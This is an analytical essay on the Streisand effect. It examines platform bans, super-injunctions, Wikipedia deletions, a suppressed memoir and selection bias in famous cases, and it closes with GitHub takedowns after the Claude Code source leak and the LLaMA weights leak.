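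In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2021), Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied activity and tone in two Reddit communities that moved to their own websites. Vu and colleagues report that former members of one of them, r/The_Donald, posted less after the move but used more toxic language and showed more signs of radicalisation. The ban may therefore have backfired if it was meant to make members less extreme, though the platform could call it a success if the aim was to stop other users from seeing the material.

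Removals can also fail without causing a Streisand effect. Facebook's attempts to remove anti-vaccine content didn't reduce overall engagement with such content on the platform, according to a study in *Science Advances* mentioned in a news report that the weblog Desdemona Despair reposted. Timing may explain some failures. Vu and colleagues cite research on Facebook posts around the attack on the Capitol showing that late removals achieved little because people had already reacted to most of the posts.

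### Videos that YouTube stopped recommending

A platform can also leave material up but make it harder to come across. In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would stop recommending what it called "borderline content" and videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Anyone with a link could still watch them. YouTube didn't publish a list of the affected videos, so viewers couldn't tell which ones they were. This is friction in Roberts's sense, and apart from the general announcement, it gives people little to resent or report on.

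Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues (2021), in *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms*, tested whether people then shared such videos less on other sites. They searched 827 million tweets and 79 million Reddit posts from the four months on either side of the announcement for links to YouTube. Without an official list, they used groups of videos that YouTube had probably stopped recommending, along with a comparison group from mainstream news channels. Their method, called an interrupted time series, tests for both a sudden jump at the time of the announcement and a change in the trend afterwards:

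| Group of videos | Sharing on Twitter | Sharing on Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| 6,752 videos that software had labelled as conspiracy theories | Downward trend | Downward trend |
| Videos from politically extreme "alternative influence" channels | Downward trend | Downward trend |
| All videos from 80 channels that specialised in conspiracy theories | No significant change | Jump of about 16% |
| Videos from mainstream news channels | Upward trend | Jump and upward trend |

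The labelled conspiracy videos' share of all YouTube links fell by 21 percent on Twitter and 41 percent on Reddit between the two periods. Some of this fall may be due to how researchers compiled the list of videos, which was by recording what YouTube recommended. The list would miss any conspiracy video that came out after the change and that YouTube never recommended, however often people shared it, so sharing of the listed videos would tend to fall over time. The group of 80 channels doesn't have this problem because it includes everything they posted, and sharing of those videos didn't fall. However, sharing of videos from the "alternative influence" channels did fall, which the list of recommendations can't explain.

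Buntain and colleagues suggest two reasons for the jump on Reddit. The channels may have switched to milder videos that YouTube would still recommend, or YouTube may have replaced the videos it held back with others from the same channels. The second would be an unusual kind of displacement, since viewers would stay on YouTube and move to slightly different conspiracy videos. The study measured sharing rather than viewing, so the number of links may overstate or understate how much people watched the videos.

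Buntain and colleagues contrast this approach with the deletion of *Plandemic*, a video full of false claims about COVID-19 that spread rapidly in early May 2020. After YouTube took it down, links to the original soon disappeared from Twitter, but people uploaded copies and shared them for the rest of the month. They also posted links to the video on BitChute, a video site with much looser rules. Supporters presented the main speaker as a whistleblower, and the deletion was consistent with that portrayal.

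The researchers think much of this might not have happened if YouTube had stopped recommending the video instead of deleting it. That is plausible, but people were already spreading *Plandemic* by posting links, which a change in recommendations wouldn't have stopped. The copies show that the deletion moved the video elsewhere, but not that it increased the total audience, because nobody knows how many people would have watched the original if YouTube had left it up.

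## What famous cases show and what they hide

Most people know the Streisand effect from a few famous cases. These cases show how an attempt to suppress information can spread it, because we can follow them almost day by day. But they are a poor guide to how often this happens, since few people would have heard of them if the suppression had worked.

### Trafigura and the parliamentary question

Trafigura, an oil trading company based in London, faced allegations that toxic waste dumped in Ivory Coast in 2006 had made thousands of people ill. On 11 September 2009, the company and its solicitors, Carter-Ruck, got an injunction from the High Court to stop newspapers publishing the Minton report, a document about the incident. It was a super-injunction, which also barred the press from reporting that the order existed.

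The order held for a month. Then Paul Farrelly, a Labour MP and former journalist, tabled a question in Parliament about how well the law protected whistleblowers and press freedom. He mentioned Trafigura's injunction and an earlier one obtained by Barclays Bank. According to Press Gazette, a trade magazine for journalists, Carter-Ruck used the existing order to stop *The Guardian* reporting the question. On the evening of 12 October, the newspaper's website ran a story about a parliamentary question that it wasn't allowed to describe. Reidy (2009), in *Carter-Ruck*, picks out the story's "tantalising" phrase "Legal obstacles, which cannot be identified".

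Parliament publishes MPs' questions, so readers only had to work out which one it was, and Twitter users did so overnight. The writer Richard Wilson covered the story on his blog the same evening, in *The Parliamentary Question Carter Ruck and Trafigura don’t want you to see* (Wilson, 2009). Before midnight, commenters on the post were planning a silent protest outside Carter-Ruck's office. Carter-Ruck gave way on 13 October. By 17 October, Trafigura had also stopped trying to conceal the Minton report, and the free-expression campaign group Index on Censorship (2009) was linking to it.

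Jansen and Martin describe the injunction as an attempt to stop the press reporting Farrelly's question, but it predated the question by about a month and originally targeted the report. Few people read parliamentary questions, so the attempt to hide this one almost certainly spread it. The effect on the report is harder to judge, because without the injunction a national newspaper would probably have published it in September, to plenty of readers. The injunction delayed the report by five weeks and may then have brought it a larger audience than it would otherwise have had, but none of these accounts gives readership figures.

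Trafigura also had unusually strong opponents. *The Guardian* had lawyers and could publicise the dispute on its front page. *The Independent* mentioned that newspapers often help sympathetic MPs write parliamentary questions, so Farrelly's may have been part of an organised campaign. The attempt to stop the press reporting Parliament also angered people who had no particular interest in toxic waste. Head of Legal (2009), a weblog on British law, argued that the original injunction was defensible because even an unattractive company must be able to prepare its legal defence in private.

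The Barclays injunction came from the same court in the same year as Trafigura's, which makes the two cases useful to compare. In March 2009, a judge ordered *The Guardian* to take seven leaked memoranda about tax avoidance off its website. Copies were already on WikiLeaks, and a member of the House of Lords told Parliament where to find them. The injunction stood anyway, and the case is far less famous than Trafigura's. That may be because Barclays' lawyers, unlike Trafigura's, hadn't tried to stop the press reporting Parliament, but two cases aren't enough to be sure.

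### Two Wikipedia articles

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that keeps a confidential list of web addresses showing child sexual abuse. Most British internet providers block the addresses on the list. In December 2008, the IWF added Wikipedia's article on *Virgin Killer*, a 1976 album by the German rock band Scorpions. The article reproduced the album's original cover, which shows a naked girl.

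Several providers displayed an ordinary error message in place of the article, so readers couldn't tell that anyone had blocked it. A technical side effect revealed the block. The providers were sending all their Wikipedia traffic through a few filtering machines, so a large part of the British public appeared to share a handful of internet addresses. Wikipedia's administrators could no longer ban one vandal without banning everyone behind the same address, so they stopped anonymous editing from those addresses. Thousands of people who had never heard of the album ran into the restriction, and the press picked up the story.

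The IWF took the article off its list after four days, saying that the image had been widely available for many years and admitting that its efforts had had the opposite of their intended effect. Views of the article had soared, but they are only a rough measure of what the block did. They include readers all over the world, most of whom could open the page throughout, and leave out people who saw the cover in newspapers or on shopping sites. The IWF's list also contained hundreds of other addresses that week, but outsiders couldn't look for them because they didn't know what they were.

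In March 2013, the DCRI, then France's domestic intelligence agency, told the Wikimedia Foundation, the American charity that hosts Wikipedia, that a French article about a military radio station at Pierre-sur-Haute contained classified information. The foundation asked which passage was the problem. The DCRI wouldn't say, and the foundation refused to delete the article. In early April, the DCRI summoned Rémi Mathis, a volunteer administrator and the president of the French Wikipedia association, who had played no part in writing the article. He deleted it under threat of arrest, then warned his fellow administrators about what had happened. A volunteer in Switzerland soon restored it.

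The article became the most viewed page on French Wikipedia, with more than 120,000 views over the following weekend, and volunteers translated it into other languages. This case is probably the best evidence for a Streisand effect among the famous ones. The remote radio mast was not otherwise in the news, and the article had been online for years without drawing much notice. Much of its content came from a television report that the air force had helped to make, so a new leak can't explain the interest either.

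It is less clear that the secret spread. The DCRI never identified the classified passage, so most of those readers couldn't have known which sentence mattered, if any did. But a foreign intelligence service had learned, from the deletion attempt alone, that something in a short public article was worth protecting.

In both cases, volunteers could see what had happened and could tell the public themselves. Wikipedia keeps a public log of deletions, and its editors argue about them openly. The owner of a small personal website might have deleted the page about the radio station without telling anyone.

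### A memoir its author may not promote

Sarah Wynn-Williams was a director of global public policy at Facebook, now Meta, until the company fired her in 2017. She accepted $780,000 and agreed not to disparage the company. In March 2025, the American publisher Flatiron Books announced her memoir, *Careless People*, and released it about a week later, on 11 March. Meta went to an emergency arbitrator, a private decision-maker who can rule quickly if a contract allows it. The Bookseller reported that on 12 March the arbitrator temporarily barred Wynn-Williams from promoting the book or distributing more copies.

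The order did not stop the publisher Macmillan, which owns Flatiron and hadn't signed her severance agreement. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), Macmillan said the order had "no impact" on it and that it would keep promoting the book. Readers could therefore hear about the order and buy a copy the same day, much as American readers could hear about a school ban and borrow the book from a library elsewhere.

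*Book By Muzzled Author on Facebook Sells 60,000 Copies* (Cader, 2025) gives two first-week sales figures for the memoir *Careless People*. The publisher claimed 60,000 copies in all formats, while BookScan, which tracks print sales, recorded just over 18,500 hardcovers. E-books and audiobooks presumably account for much of the difference. The memoir then topped the *New York Times* bestseller list, and Engadget concluded in *‘Careless People’ hits the top of the New York Times bestseller list* that Meta's legal moves had the opposite of their intended effect.

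That is plausible, but the book had been on sale for only a day when the arbitrator ruled, so there is no earlier period to compare with the first week. The book also had other publicity. Its publisher was selling it as an "explosive insider account" of Mark Zuckerberg and other well-known executives, and its surprise announcement was news. Engadget's *Meta is trying to stop a former employee from promoting her book* describes Meta's loud public campaign against it, and several former employees publicly disputed her account. A company can publicize a book by arguing with it, even without trying to suppress it. To isolate the effect of the order, we would need to know how the book would have sold with the same public quarrel but no arbitration, when Wynn-Williams could also have given interviews, which usually help sell books.

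The order has been more successful at silencing the author. In May 2026, she sat silently on a panel at the Hay literary festival in Wales. Tim Wu, a law professor on the panel, said it was the only book event where he had seen a standing ovation (CzechCrunch, *Šířila Facebook po světě, pak popsala temnou stránku Zuckerberga*). She sued Meta in June. She says Meta wants $50,000 for each violation of the agreement, and Meta replied that she is using the courts to sell books (ABC News (2026), *Former executive sues Meta over attempts to 'silence' her memoir, 'Careless People'*). On 4 September, a federal judge ruled that she had waited too long to challenge the order in court, having taken part in the arbitration for over a year (Atkins (2026), *Ex-Facebook Exec Must Arbitrate Memoir Publicity Fight*).

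She claims in her lawsuit that Meta also wants to frighten other potential critics. If so, Meta might consider the order worthwhile even if it led to thousands of extra sales. The book's place on the bestseller list could encourage another former employee to write a memoir, or the $50,000 penalties could deter them.

A similar dispute arose in February 2026, when the American talk-show host Stephen Colbert told viewers that lawyers for his network, CBS, had kept his interview with James Talarico, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas, off the air. CBS said it hadn't prohibited the interview and had only warned that broadcasting it could oblige the network to give rival candidates equal time. The show put the interview on YouTube, where millions watched it. But Colbert's broadcasts already drew an audience in the millions, and Talarico was about two weeks from a closely watched primary,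 so the interview wouldn't have been obscure anyway. If CBS's account is right, it is also doubtful that this was an attempt at suppression.

### Five ways to reduce outrage

Jansen and Martin try to explain why some attempts at censorship provoke an outcry and others don't. They start from Martin's earlier work on how people in power limit public anger over acts such as police beatings and massacres. He identified five tactics, each with a counter-tactic that opponents can use. Meta's dispute with Wynn-Williams has examples of most of them:

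| Censor's tactic | Opponents' counter-tactic | In the dispute over *Careless People* |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the censorship | Expose it | Meta did the reverse and announced the ruling as a victory |
| Devalue the target | Show the target's worth | Meta said it had fired Wynn-Williams for "poor performance and toxic behavior" |
| Reinterpret what happened, by lying, playing it down, blaming others or framing it favourably | Explain why it is unjust | Meta called the memoir a "new book of old news" |
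| Use official channels to make the action look fair | Discredit those channels and seek public support | Meta used arbitration, which her lawyer called a "secret proceeding" |
| Intimidate or reward people | Resist threats and refuse rewards | Meta paid $780,000 in severance and now seeks $50,000 per violation |

Jansen and Martin also look at censorship that didn't backfire, which most writers on the subject ignore. Soviet censors secretly cut passages from the supposedly complete works of Lenin, and the cuts became public only after the Soviet Union collapsed. American officials denied for years that the CIA had plotted with the mafia to kill Fidel Castro, and dismissed as cranks the reporters who pursued the story. A Senate inquiry confirmed the plot in 1975, soon after the Watergate scandal, when the public had little outrage left. In 1996 the New Zealand investigator Nicky Hager published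 a book about Echelon, a surveillance system run by the United States and four allies, but it reached few people who weren't already worried about spying.

They compare the information in such cases to an onion. A few people at the centre know almost everything, those in the next layer know less, and most of the public, on the outside, know nothing. Censorship can therefore succeed without being complete. Hager's readers knew about Echelon, yet most people first heard of surveillance on that scale from Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013.

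The framework describes disputes well but is much less useful for predicting how they will end. Jansen and Martin think that hiding the censorship was enough for Lenin's works and Echelon, while the CIA plot took all five tactics. Meta used four and the book still became a bestseller. The number of tactics evidently doesn't determine the outcome, and Jansen and Martin don't claim that it does. They write that censorship backfires when the methods "fail in a major way", but the only sign of a failed method they give is the backfire itself.

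Their discussion of Streisand's lawsuit has the same problem. They suggest that her demand for $50 million might have intimidated the photographer into giving in if it had stayed private, but that it increased public outrage once the press reported it. The same demand can therefore count as a tactic for reducing outrage or as a cause of it, and we can't tell which until we know what happened.

One part of Jansen and Martin's framework could be tested. They say that media coverage is crucial and that a successful cover-up may make the other tactics unnecessary, which implies that censorship will backfire more often when the target can reach a large audience and is willing to fight. Trafigura faced a newspaper, the DCRI faced Wikipedia's volunteers, Meta faced a publisher and CBS faced its own talk-show host. These cases all fit, but we know about them because the target reached an audience.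 A proper test would take a batch of new legal threats, score each target's access to the media before anyone knew the result, and then see which threats backfired. Jansen and Martin's aim was more practical, in part to offer "moral support and guidance to opponents of censorship".

The framework also covers outrage, which can grow without the material reaching many more people. In 2012, a Scottish council banned a nine-year-old, Martha Payne, from photographing her school lunches for her blog, then backed down after widespread criticism. People often cite this as a Streisand effect, although by Jansen and Martin's own account the blog had received three million hits in the two months before the ban, after the chef Jamie Oliver praised it. The ban certainly backfired as censorship, but the criticism doesn't show how many readers the ban added to a blog that was already so popular.

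### How a collection of cases misleads

Jansen and Martin acknowledge that a study limited to Streisand effects has no control group. They compare such a study to looking for the causes of success by studying only successful companies, which would never reveal how many failed companies did the same things. They also include cases in which censorship didn't backfire, which partly solves the problem. But the most successful censorship leaves nothing to study, so even in these cases the secret eventually came out.

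Many attempts at suppression are well known only because they failed, so using them to estimate how often suppression fails introduces selection bias. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 attempts backfire, a true rate of 2 percent. Journalists and compilers of lists record 90 percent of the backfires (18) but only 0.5 percent of the 980 attempts that succeed quietly (about 5). Someone who reads the whole record will find 23 cases, 18 of them backfires, and may reasonably conclude that most attempts backfire.

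In general, the odds of a backfire in the record are the true odds multiplied by how much more likely people are to record a backfire than a quiet success. Here that is 0.9 / 0.005 = 180, so

(20 / 980) × 180 ≈ 3.7,

or nearly four recorded backfires for every recorded success. The multiplier is so large that the record hardly responds to the true rate. With the same chances of being recorded, different true rates would give these results:

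| True rate of backfire | Backfires recorded | Quiet successes recorded | Backfires as a share of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.5 | 5.0 | 47% |
| 2% | 18 | 4.9 | 79% |
| 10% | 90 | 4.5 | 95% |

If the true rate of backfires were 20 times as high, their share of the record would only double. In a list that includes only Streisand effects, such as Wikipedia's, the share is 100 percent whatever the true rate.

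The same bias makes the effect look larger than it is, because an attempt that draws 100,000 extra readers is more likely to make the news than one that draws 50. It also leads people to count cases that weren't Streisand effects, where the information would have reached its audience without the attempt to suppress it.

Knowing the true rate still wouldn't tell us whether suppression spreads information on average. Suppose each of the 20 backfires brings in 100,000 extra readers and each of the 980 successes prevents 100 people from reading something. The total change is

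20 × 100,000 − 980 × 100 = 1,902,000,

or about 1,900 extra readers per attempt, even though 98 percent of the censors got what they wanted. If each backfire brought in only 4,000 readers, the total would be a loss of 18,000. Someone deciding whether to send a legal letter may therefore be right to expect success and still be taking a bad risk, depending on how much worse a large audience would be than a small one.

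### Counting the attempts nobody hears about

To estimate how often suppression backfires, we need to know how many attempts there were. That number is especially hard to find for secret court orders. The term "super-injunction" became well known only with the Trafigura case, and journalists soon wanted to know how many others existed. According to Index on Censorship, Farrelly asked the government in 2009 and learned that the High Court kept no record of the injunctions it granted against the press. The media lawyer Mark Stephens estimated that 200 to 300 were in force at any one time.

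Two years later, a committee under Lord Neuberger, one of England's most senior judges, reported on the subject. When a television journalist asked him how many super-injunctions and anonymous injunctions the courts had granted since 2000, he couldn't give a precise number (Townend, 2011, *How many super injunctions and anonymous privacy injunctions are there?*). The committee's report explains that estimates also depend on the definition, because people were using "super-injunction" for orders that only kept the parties' names secret (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2011). The first official statistics cover only August to December 2011 (RPC, *MoJ publishes first statistics on privacy injunctions*).

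Stephens estimated that 250 injunctions were in force in 2009. If as many as five of them had collapsed as publicly as Trafigura's, the rate would have been 2 percent. But his estimate covers injunctions in general, and super-injunctions may have been more likely to collapse because journalists find the secrecy itself offensive.

Copyright owners have asked Google to remove more than ten billion web addresses from its search results, according to the company's transparency report. Lumen, a public archive of removal requests to Google and other companies, holds tens of millions of notices. If one in a million of the addresses reported to Google had produced a Streisand effect, there would be more than 10,000 cases, many times more than anyone has listed.

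But dividing the number of famous cases by ten billion requests would give a misleadingly low rate. Most of these requests come from automated systems looking for pirated films, music and books, and a single pirate site may account for millions of addresses. They have little in common with a celebrity's demand to remove one photograph. A useful rate would divide by the number of attempts similar to the one in question, but there is no count of legal letters between private parties because neither side has to report them.

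Researchers can avoid the problem by following every removal in a full set, whatever happened next. Xue and colleagues did something close to this in 2016 with web addresses that Google had delisted and others then republished. On average, republication didn't cause a jump in traffic, although it did for some addresses. The study of 468 banned library books took the same approach and also found a clear increase only for a small group of titles.

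### What the experiments can answer

Some sceptics go further and suggest that the whole effect might be an illusion created by selecting famous cases. The usual reply is that experiments have found a real rise in desire for censored material. In their experiment with the censored tape, Worchel and colleagues chose in advance who would hear about the censorship and counted both the students who reacted and those who didn't, so that kind of selection can't explain the rise they found.

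The reply shows that one of the proposed causes exists, but it doesn't measure how often suppression spreads information, because the experimenters told every censored group about the censorship. Outside the laboratory, most people never hear that someone has deleted a post or withdrawn a book. If only 30 of 1,000 attempts become public, resentment and curiosity about the censorship can produce at most 30 Streisand effects, however strongly people react.

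A better objection to the sceptics is that the record misses small backfires as well as quiet successes. A company that ran diving trips in the Maldives once sued the owners of a popular scuba forum because users had claimed its equipment was unsafe. The lawsuit didn't make the national news, but word of it spread widely among divers, who were the company's potential customers. If the 1,000 attempts in the example included another 80 backfires that no journalist noticed, the true rate would be 10 percent, not 2.

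## Takedowns of leaked code and released AI models

The code-sharing website GitHub publishes the copyright complaints it acts on, whereas nobody counts the legal letters that private parties send each other. The complaints are usually takedown notices, which are formal demands that a host remove material. In the United States, these notices mostly rely on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). GitHub processed 2,661 takedown notices in 2025, affecting 47,228 projects, according to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims*.

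The following spring, GitHub received a takedown notice that became notorious. The American AI company Anthropic had accidentally published the source code of its programming assistant, Claude Code, and wanted the copies removed. A commenter on Slashdot's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedown Requests To Remove 8,000+ Copies of Claude Code* (2026) doubted that the takedown would limit the damage and thought "it might well exacerbate it".

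### How code differs from a photograph

A copy of a program works as well as the original, and a programmer who downloads a project from GitHub normally gets its whole history. But most programs are too long to paste into a post. In 2007, users of the news site Digg could keep reposting a key for unlocking high-definition DVDs because it was only 32 characters long. Half a million lines of code have to be hosted somewhere, and whoever controls the host has some power over who gets them.

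GitHub can remove copies more easily than most hosts because it tracks them. When a user presses the "fork" button on a project, called a repository, GitHub makes a personal copy and records its link to the original. The company can therefore disable a repository and its forks all at once. No newspaper editor or court could do that to the copies of Image 3850, which people had saved separately and posted on unconnected websites.

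Programmers can also get around a takedown by writing a new program that does the same job, because copyright protects the text of a program but not the ideas in it. This workaround has no real equivalent for photographs. Translating the old text into another programming language may still infringe, and the boundary between a translation and a new program is hard to define.

### What GitHub does with a notice

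GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* sets out roughly this procedure:

1. The copyright owner checks that the copy is unauthorised and sends GitHub a notice.
2. GitHub posts the notice in a public repository and sends the user a link to it.
3. If the complaint covers only part of the project, the user has about one business day to change it. If it covers everything, GitHub disables the project without waiting.
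4. The user can reply with a counter-notice. GitHub then restores the project unless the owner goes to court within about two weeks.

GitHub removes personal information from takedown notices before posting them, but anyone can read the rest. A company that asks GitHub to remove its secret therefore also reveals publicly that the secret is there, much as Wikipedia's deletion log does.

GitHub used to disable every fork along with its parent. In 2014 it announced in *A Better DMCA Process* that copyright owners would have to name each fork they wanted removed. It still makes exceptions, and it made them for two complaints that Anthropic sent in March 2025. In response to one, GitHub (2025) disabled a network of 438 repositories, because the network had more than 100 members and Anthropic alleged that all or most of the forks infringed as much as the parent. In the other complaint, Anthropic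 had listed every fork it knew of, but people were still making new ones, so GitHub (2025) disabled the whole network of 15 repositories.

These exceptions make the yearly totals fluctuate. GitHub took down nearly half of 2025's removed repositories in August and November, which TorrentFreak attributes to a few bulk complaints against projects with many forks.

Users rarely contest takedowns. In 2024, GitHub took down 31,151 repositories, and only 41 notices ended in a challenge or a retraction, which kept 103 repositories online (TorrentFreak's *DMCA Notices Took Down 31,151 GitHub Projects Last Year*). Most of the notices may have been justified, and many users probably decided that a fork they had made with one click wasn't worth a lawsuit.

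### The leak of 31 March 2026

Claude Code runs on a programmer's own computer and sends requests to Anthropic's Claude models, which stay on the company's servers. Anthropic distributes the program in a compressed form that people can run but can't easily read. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, the company had already exposed an early version of the readable code in February 2025. The second leak was larger and went as follows:

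- On 31 March, Anthropic released version 2.1.88 with a 59.8-megabyte debugging file inside it. From this file people could get back to the readable source, which came to 512,000 lines in 1,906 files, according to The Innovation Attorney (2026), in *The Claude Source Code Leak*.
- Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, quickly spotted the file. A post on X announcing the leak had tens of millions of views in less than a day, Futurism reported.
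- Within hours, people had put the code on GitHub and begun to pick it apart (Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*).
- Late that day, GitHub received a takedown notice from Anthropic. It named a repository belonging to a user called nirholas and nearly 100 of its forks, according to Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*, a summary of reporting by Ars Technica.
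- GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories, applying the same rule for large networks as in 2025.
- Within about a day, Anthropic had retracted most of the request, leaving one repository and 96 forks (APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*).

Anthropic told Axios that human error in packaging the release caused the leak and that no sensitive customer data or credentials were exposed. Security Point Break's *Anthropic Scrambles to Contain Major Leak of ‘Claude Code’ Secrets* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that Anthropic also said its models' weights, or trained parameters, were safe. The leak was therefore a commercial embarrassment. It gave competitors a look at Anthropic's engineering and unreleased features, but nobody could use the code to run Claude without Anthropic's servers.

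### What the 8,100 repositories were

Sources use the figure of 8,100 for three different things. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) uses it for notices, and heise online's *Claude Code Leak* repeats it as the number of takedown requests. The Innovation Attorney describes more than 8,100 repositories carrying copies of the leaked code. GitHub itself reported disabling one network of about 8,100 repositories, some of which had nothing to do with the leak.

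Anthropic's official public repository for Claude Code contains documentation, examples and add-ons but not the program's source code. Developers who had forked that repository began to get takedown emails. PiunikaWeb (2026) describes one whose fork contained only add-ons, examples and documents, and another, known as Theo, who had only proposed an edit to an add-on. Most likely, the leaked copy belonged to the same fork network as the official repository, so GitHub's rule for large networks applied to both. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote that this "was not intentional" and that Anthropic was working with GitHub to fix it.

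So the 8,100 is not a count of leaked copies. Anthropic listed 97 addresses, including the parent, and the true number on GitHub lay between that and the larger figure. Neither figure would include copies that people had uploaded as new repositories rather than forked. The mistake also weakens any comparison between the 8,100 and the 438 repositories of 2025 as a measure of the leak's spread, since the 2025 network may also have contained forks without leaked code.

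The overreach was a censorship backfire because it gave developers who had never looked for the leaked code a grievance against the company, though that isn't evidence that they downloaded it. Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter about software engineering, said that filing a notice against something that breaks no copyright is "neither OK, nor legal".

### Attention before and after the notice

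By the time GitHub received the notice, the leak was already one of the most talked-about events in programming that year. On the afternoon of 31 March, anyone who wanted the code could find it in minutes, and Anthropic's competitors, who had the strongest reason to want it, also had good reason to get it quickly. Unlike the photograph of Streisand's house, the code would have reached a huge audience even if nobody had tried to suppress it.

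The takedown produced a second round of news. The *Wall Street Journal* and PCMag covered it, and the story of the wrongly disabled forks kept the coverage going for another day or two. Some readers must have heard of the leak only then. But nobody has published hourly download figures for the leaked copies, and without them we can't say whether downloads rose after the notice or kept falling, as interest in most leaks does. It would also help to know how many people downloaded version 2.1.88 before Anthropic withdrew it, since each of them received a copy of the debugging file.

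The timing also limits how much good the notice could have done. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200,000 people would have tried to get the code if Anthropic had done nothing, half of them on the first day, and that nine in ten would have succeeded. That makes 180,000 people with a copy, of whom 90,000 have it before GitHub acts. Now suppose that news of the takedown raises the number of later seekers from 100,000 to 150,000, but that only 40 percent of these find a working copy. The total is

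90,000 + 0.4 × 150,000 = 150,000.

The takedown increased demand for the code by half in the following days but still reduced the number of people who got it. It would have raised that number only if more than 60 percent of the people who looked for the code after the takedown had obtained it. But even a perfect takedown would have left 90,000 copies in private hands.

Anthropic may have had other aims besides limiting the number of readers. Another Slashdot commenter thought the notice was smart because, if Anthropic ever sued a company for using its code, the defendant could otherwise ask why Anthropic had never tried to get the code taken down. Similarly, trade secret law generally protects only owners who take reasonable steps to keep the secret. A lawyer might therefore advise sending the notice even if she expected it to attract more readers.

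It is uncertain whether the claim would have held up in court. Claude reportedly wrote about 90 percent of Claude Code, and heise online notes that American courts have refused copyright to works that an AI system creates without human involvement. But programmers who direct an AI system and edit its output may count as authors. Under GitHub's procedure, the question need not come up unless a user contests the notice, and almost nobody does, according to the yearly figures.

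### The rewrite called claw-code

While GitHub was disabling copies, a rewrite of Claude Code became popular. Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer and heavy user of the tool, used OpenAI's programming assistant Codex to recreate the tool's core features in Python and published the result as claw-code.

In the project's introduction, Jin (2026) writes that he woke at four in the morning on 31 March to news of the leak. His girlfriend worried that Anthropic might take legal action against him for having the code on his machine, so he wrote the Python version and put it online before sunrise. Slashdot's extract from the *Wall Street Journal* gives a different order of events. It says a programmer rewrote Claude Code after Anthropic had asked for removals, to keep the information available without risking a takedown.

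If Jin's account is right, he published the rewrite many hours before GitHub received the notice, so it was prompted by the expectation of a notice rather than the notice itself. Anthropic had sent takedown notices over Claude Code a year earlier, and its reputation may have been enough. Both accounts could also be partly true, because the project changed a lot in its first days. Jin added a version in another language, Rust, and he writes that the leaked code is "no longer" part of the repository, which implies that it once was.

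GitHub users can star a repository, which works like bookmarking it. Jin's introduction claims that claw-code was the fastest repository ever to pass 50,000 stars, in two hours, and heise online calls it the fastest-growing ever without giving a source. An online directory's entry for ultraworkers' *Rewriting Project Claw Code* lists 161,396 stars and 101,024 forks. GitHub hasn't confirmed any of these records. Stars stay with a repository when its contents change, so some of the early ones may have been for the leaked code rather than the rewrite. People can also star a project they never download, and automated accounts can add stars for them. The ratio of nearly two forks for every three stars is unusually high, which is another reason to treat these counts with caution.

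Even if the stars were all real, they would measure interest in a free program that could work with any company's models. Many of its users may have cared little about the leak and wanted something like Claude Code without paying Anthropic, as users of older open alternatives already did.

Jin describes his work as a "clean-room" rewrite. The term normally means that one team studies the original program and writes a description of what it does, and a second team that has never seen the original builds a new program from that description. Jin, however, had read the leaked code. The introduction also mentions a tool for comparing the new version with a private copy of the old one. GitHub can disable a public repository, but it can't delete copies on people's own computers. Another version of the same text, *Rewriting Project Claw Code* (2026), replaces "Claude Code" with "Claw Code" throughout,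 even in a quotation from the *Wall Street Journal*.

Rewriting code doesn't always protect a project from takedown. Fans reverse-engineered two *Grand Theft Auto* games and published the code as re3 and reVC, and GitHub took both down, according to TorrentFreak's *DMCA Notices Took Down 19,276 GitHub Projects Last year*. By contrast, claw-code was still online when PiunikaWeb and heise online wrote about it.

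Jin acknowledges that the Python version also wasn't a complete replacement and had fewer working parts than the original. How much it spread Anthropic's secret depends on which secret we mean, as with Streisand's name and her photograph. The rewrite conveyed the general design to people who would never have read 512,000 lines of code. But it wasn't needed to spread the list of unreleased features, which Axios considered the real news in the leak, because journalists had already described them. The *Wall Street Journal*, for example, reported on a virtual pet called Buddy and a mode that consolidates the assistant's memories.

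### youtube-dl and LLaMA

In the best-known earlier takedown on GitHub, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) demanded the removal of youtube-dl, a public program for saving videos from YouTube and many other sites, in October 2020. It argued that the program broke YouTube's copy protection and that the program's test files used copyrighted songs as examples. GitHub disabled the main repository and 17 others.

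Users responded by uploading copies everywhere they could. One of them made the code appear inside GitHub's own public collection of takedown notices by exploiting the way GitHub stores a project and its forks together. GitHub restored the project in November, after the Electronic Frontier Foundation argued the developers' case and the developers removed the songs from the test files. It also promised a million dollars for the legal defence of developers in similar disputes.

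The RIAA's takedown of youtube-dl clearly backfired. The program ended up back on GitHub, and the RIAA's opponents had more funding. It is harder to show that more people used youtube-dl as a result. It had already been popular for years, and protesters could upload many copies without adding any users. Some people who read about the dispute surely tried the program for the first time, but nobody has separated them from the users it would have gained anyway.

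The 2023 leak of Meta's language model LLaMA is closer to the problem of dangerous AI systems because it involved the model's weights. Meta announced LLaMA in February and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them through BitTorrent, a system in which users fetch pieces of a file from each other. BitTorrent has no central copy to disable, so a takedown notice can remove a link to the file but can't remove the file itself.

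Meta sent notices to GitHub and to Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models. One notice targeted llama-dl, a short program that downloaded LLaMA's weights but didn't contain them. By then, programmers already had the smallest version of the model running on an ordinary laptop. As with Claude Code, most of the publicity had come from the leak, and the keenest users already had copies when the notices arrived.

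The notices may still have made the weights a little harder to find for people who didn't use BitTorrent. We can only follow that effect until July 2023, when Meta released the successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. Few people had a reason to look for the leaked weights after that. We can't attribute the wide use of Llama models today to the failed takedown, because Meta chose to give the later ones away.

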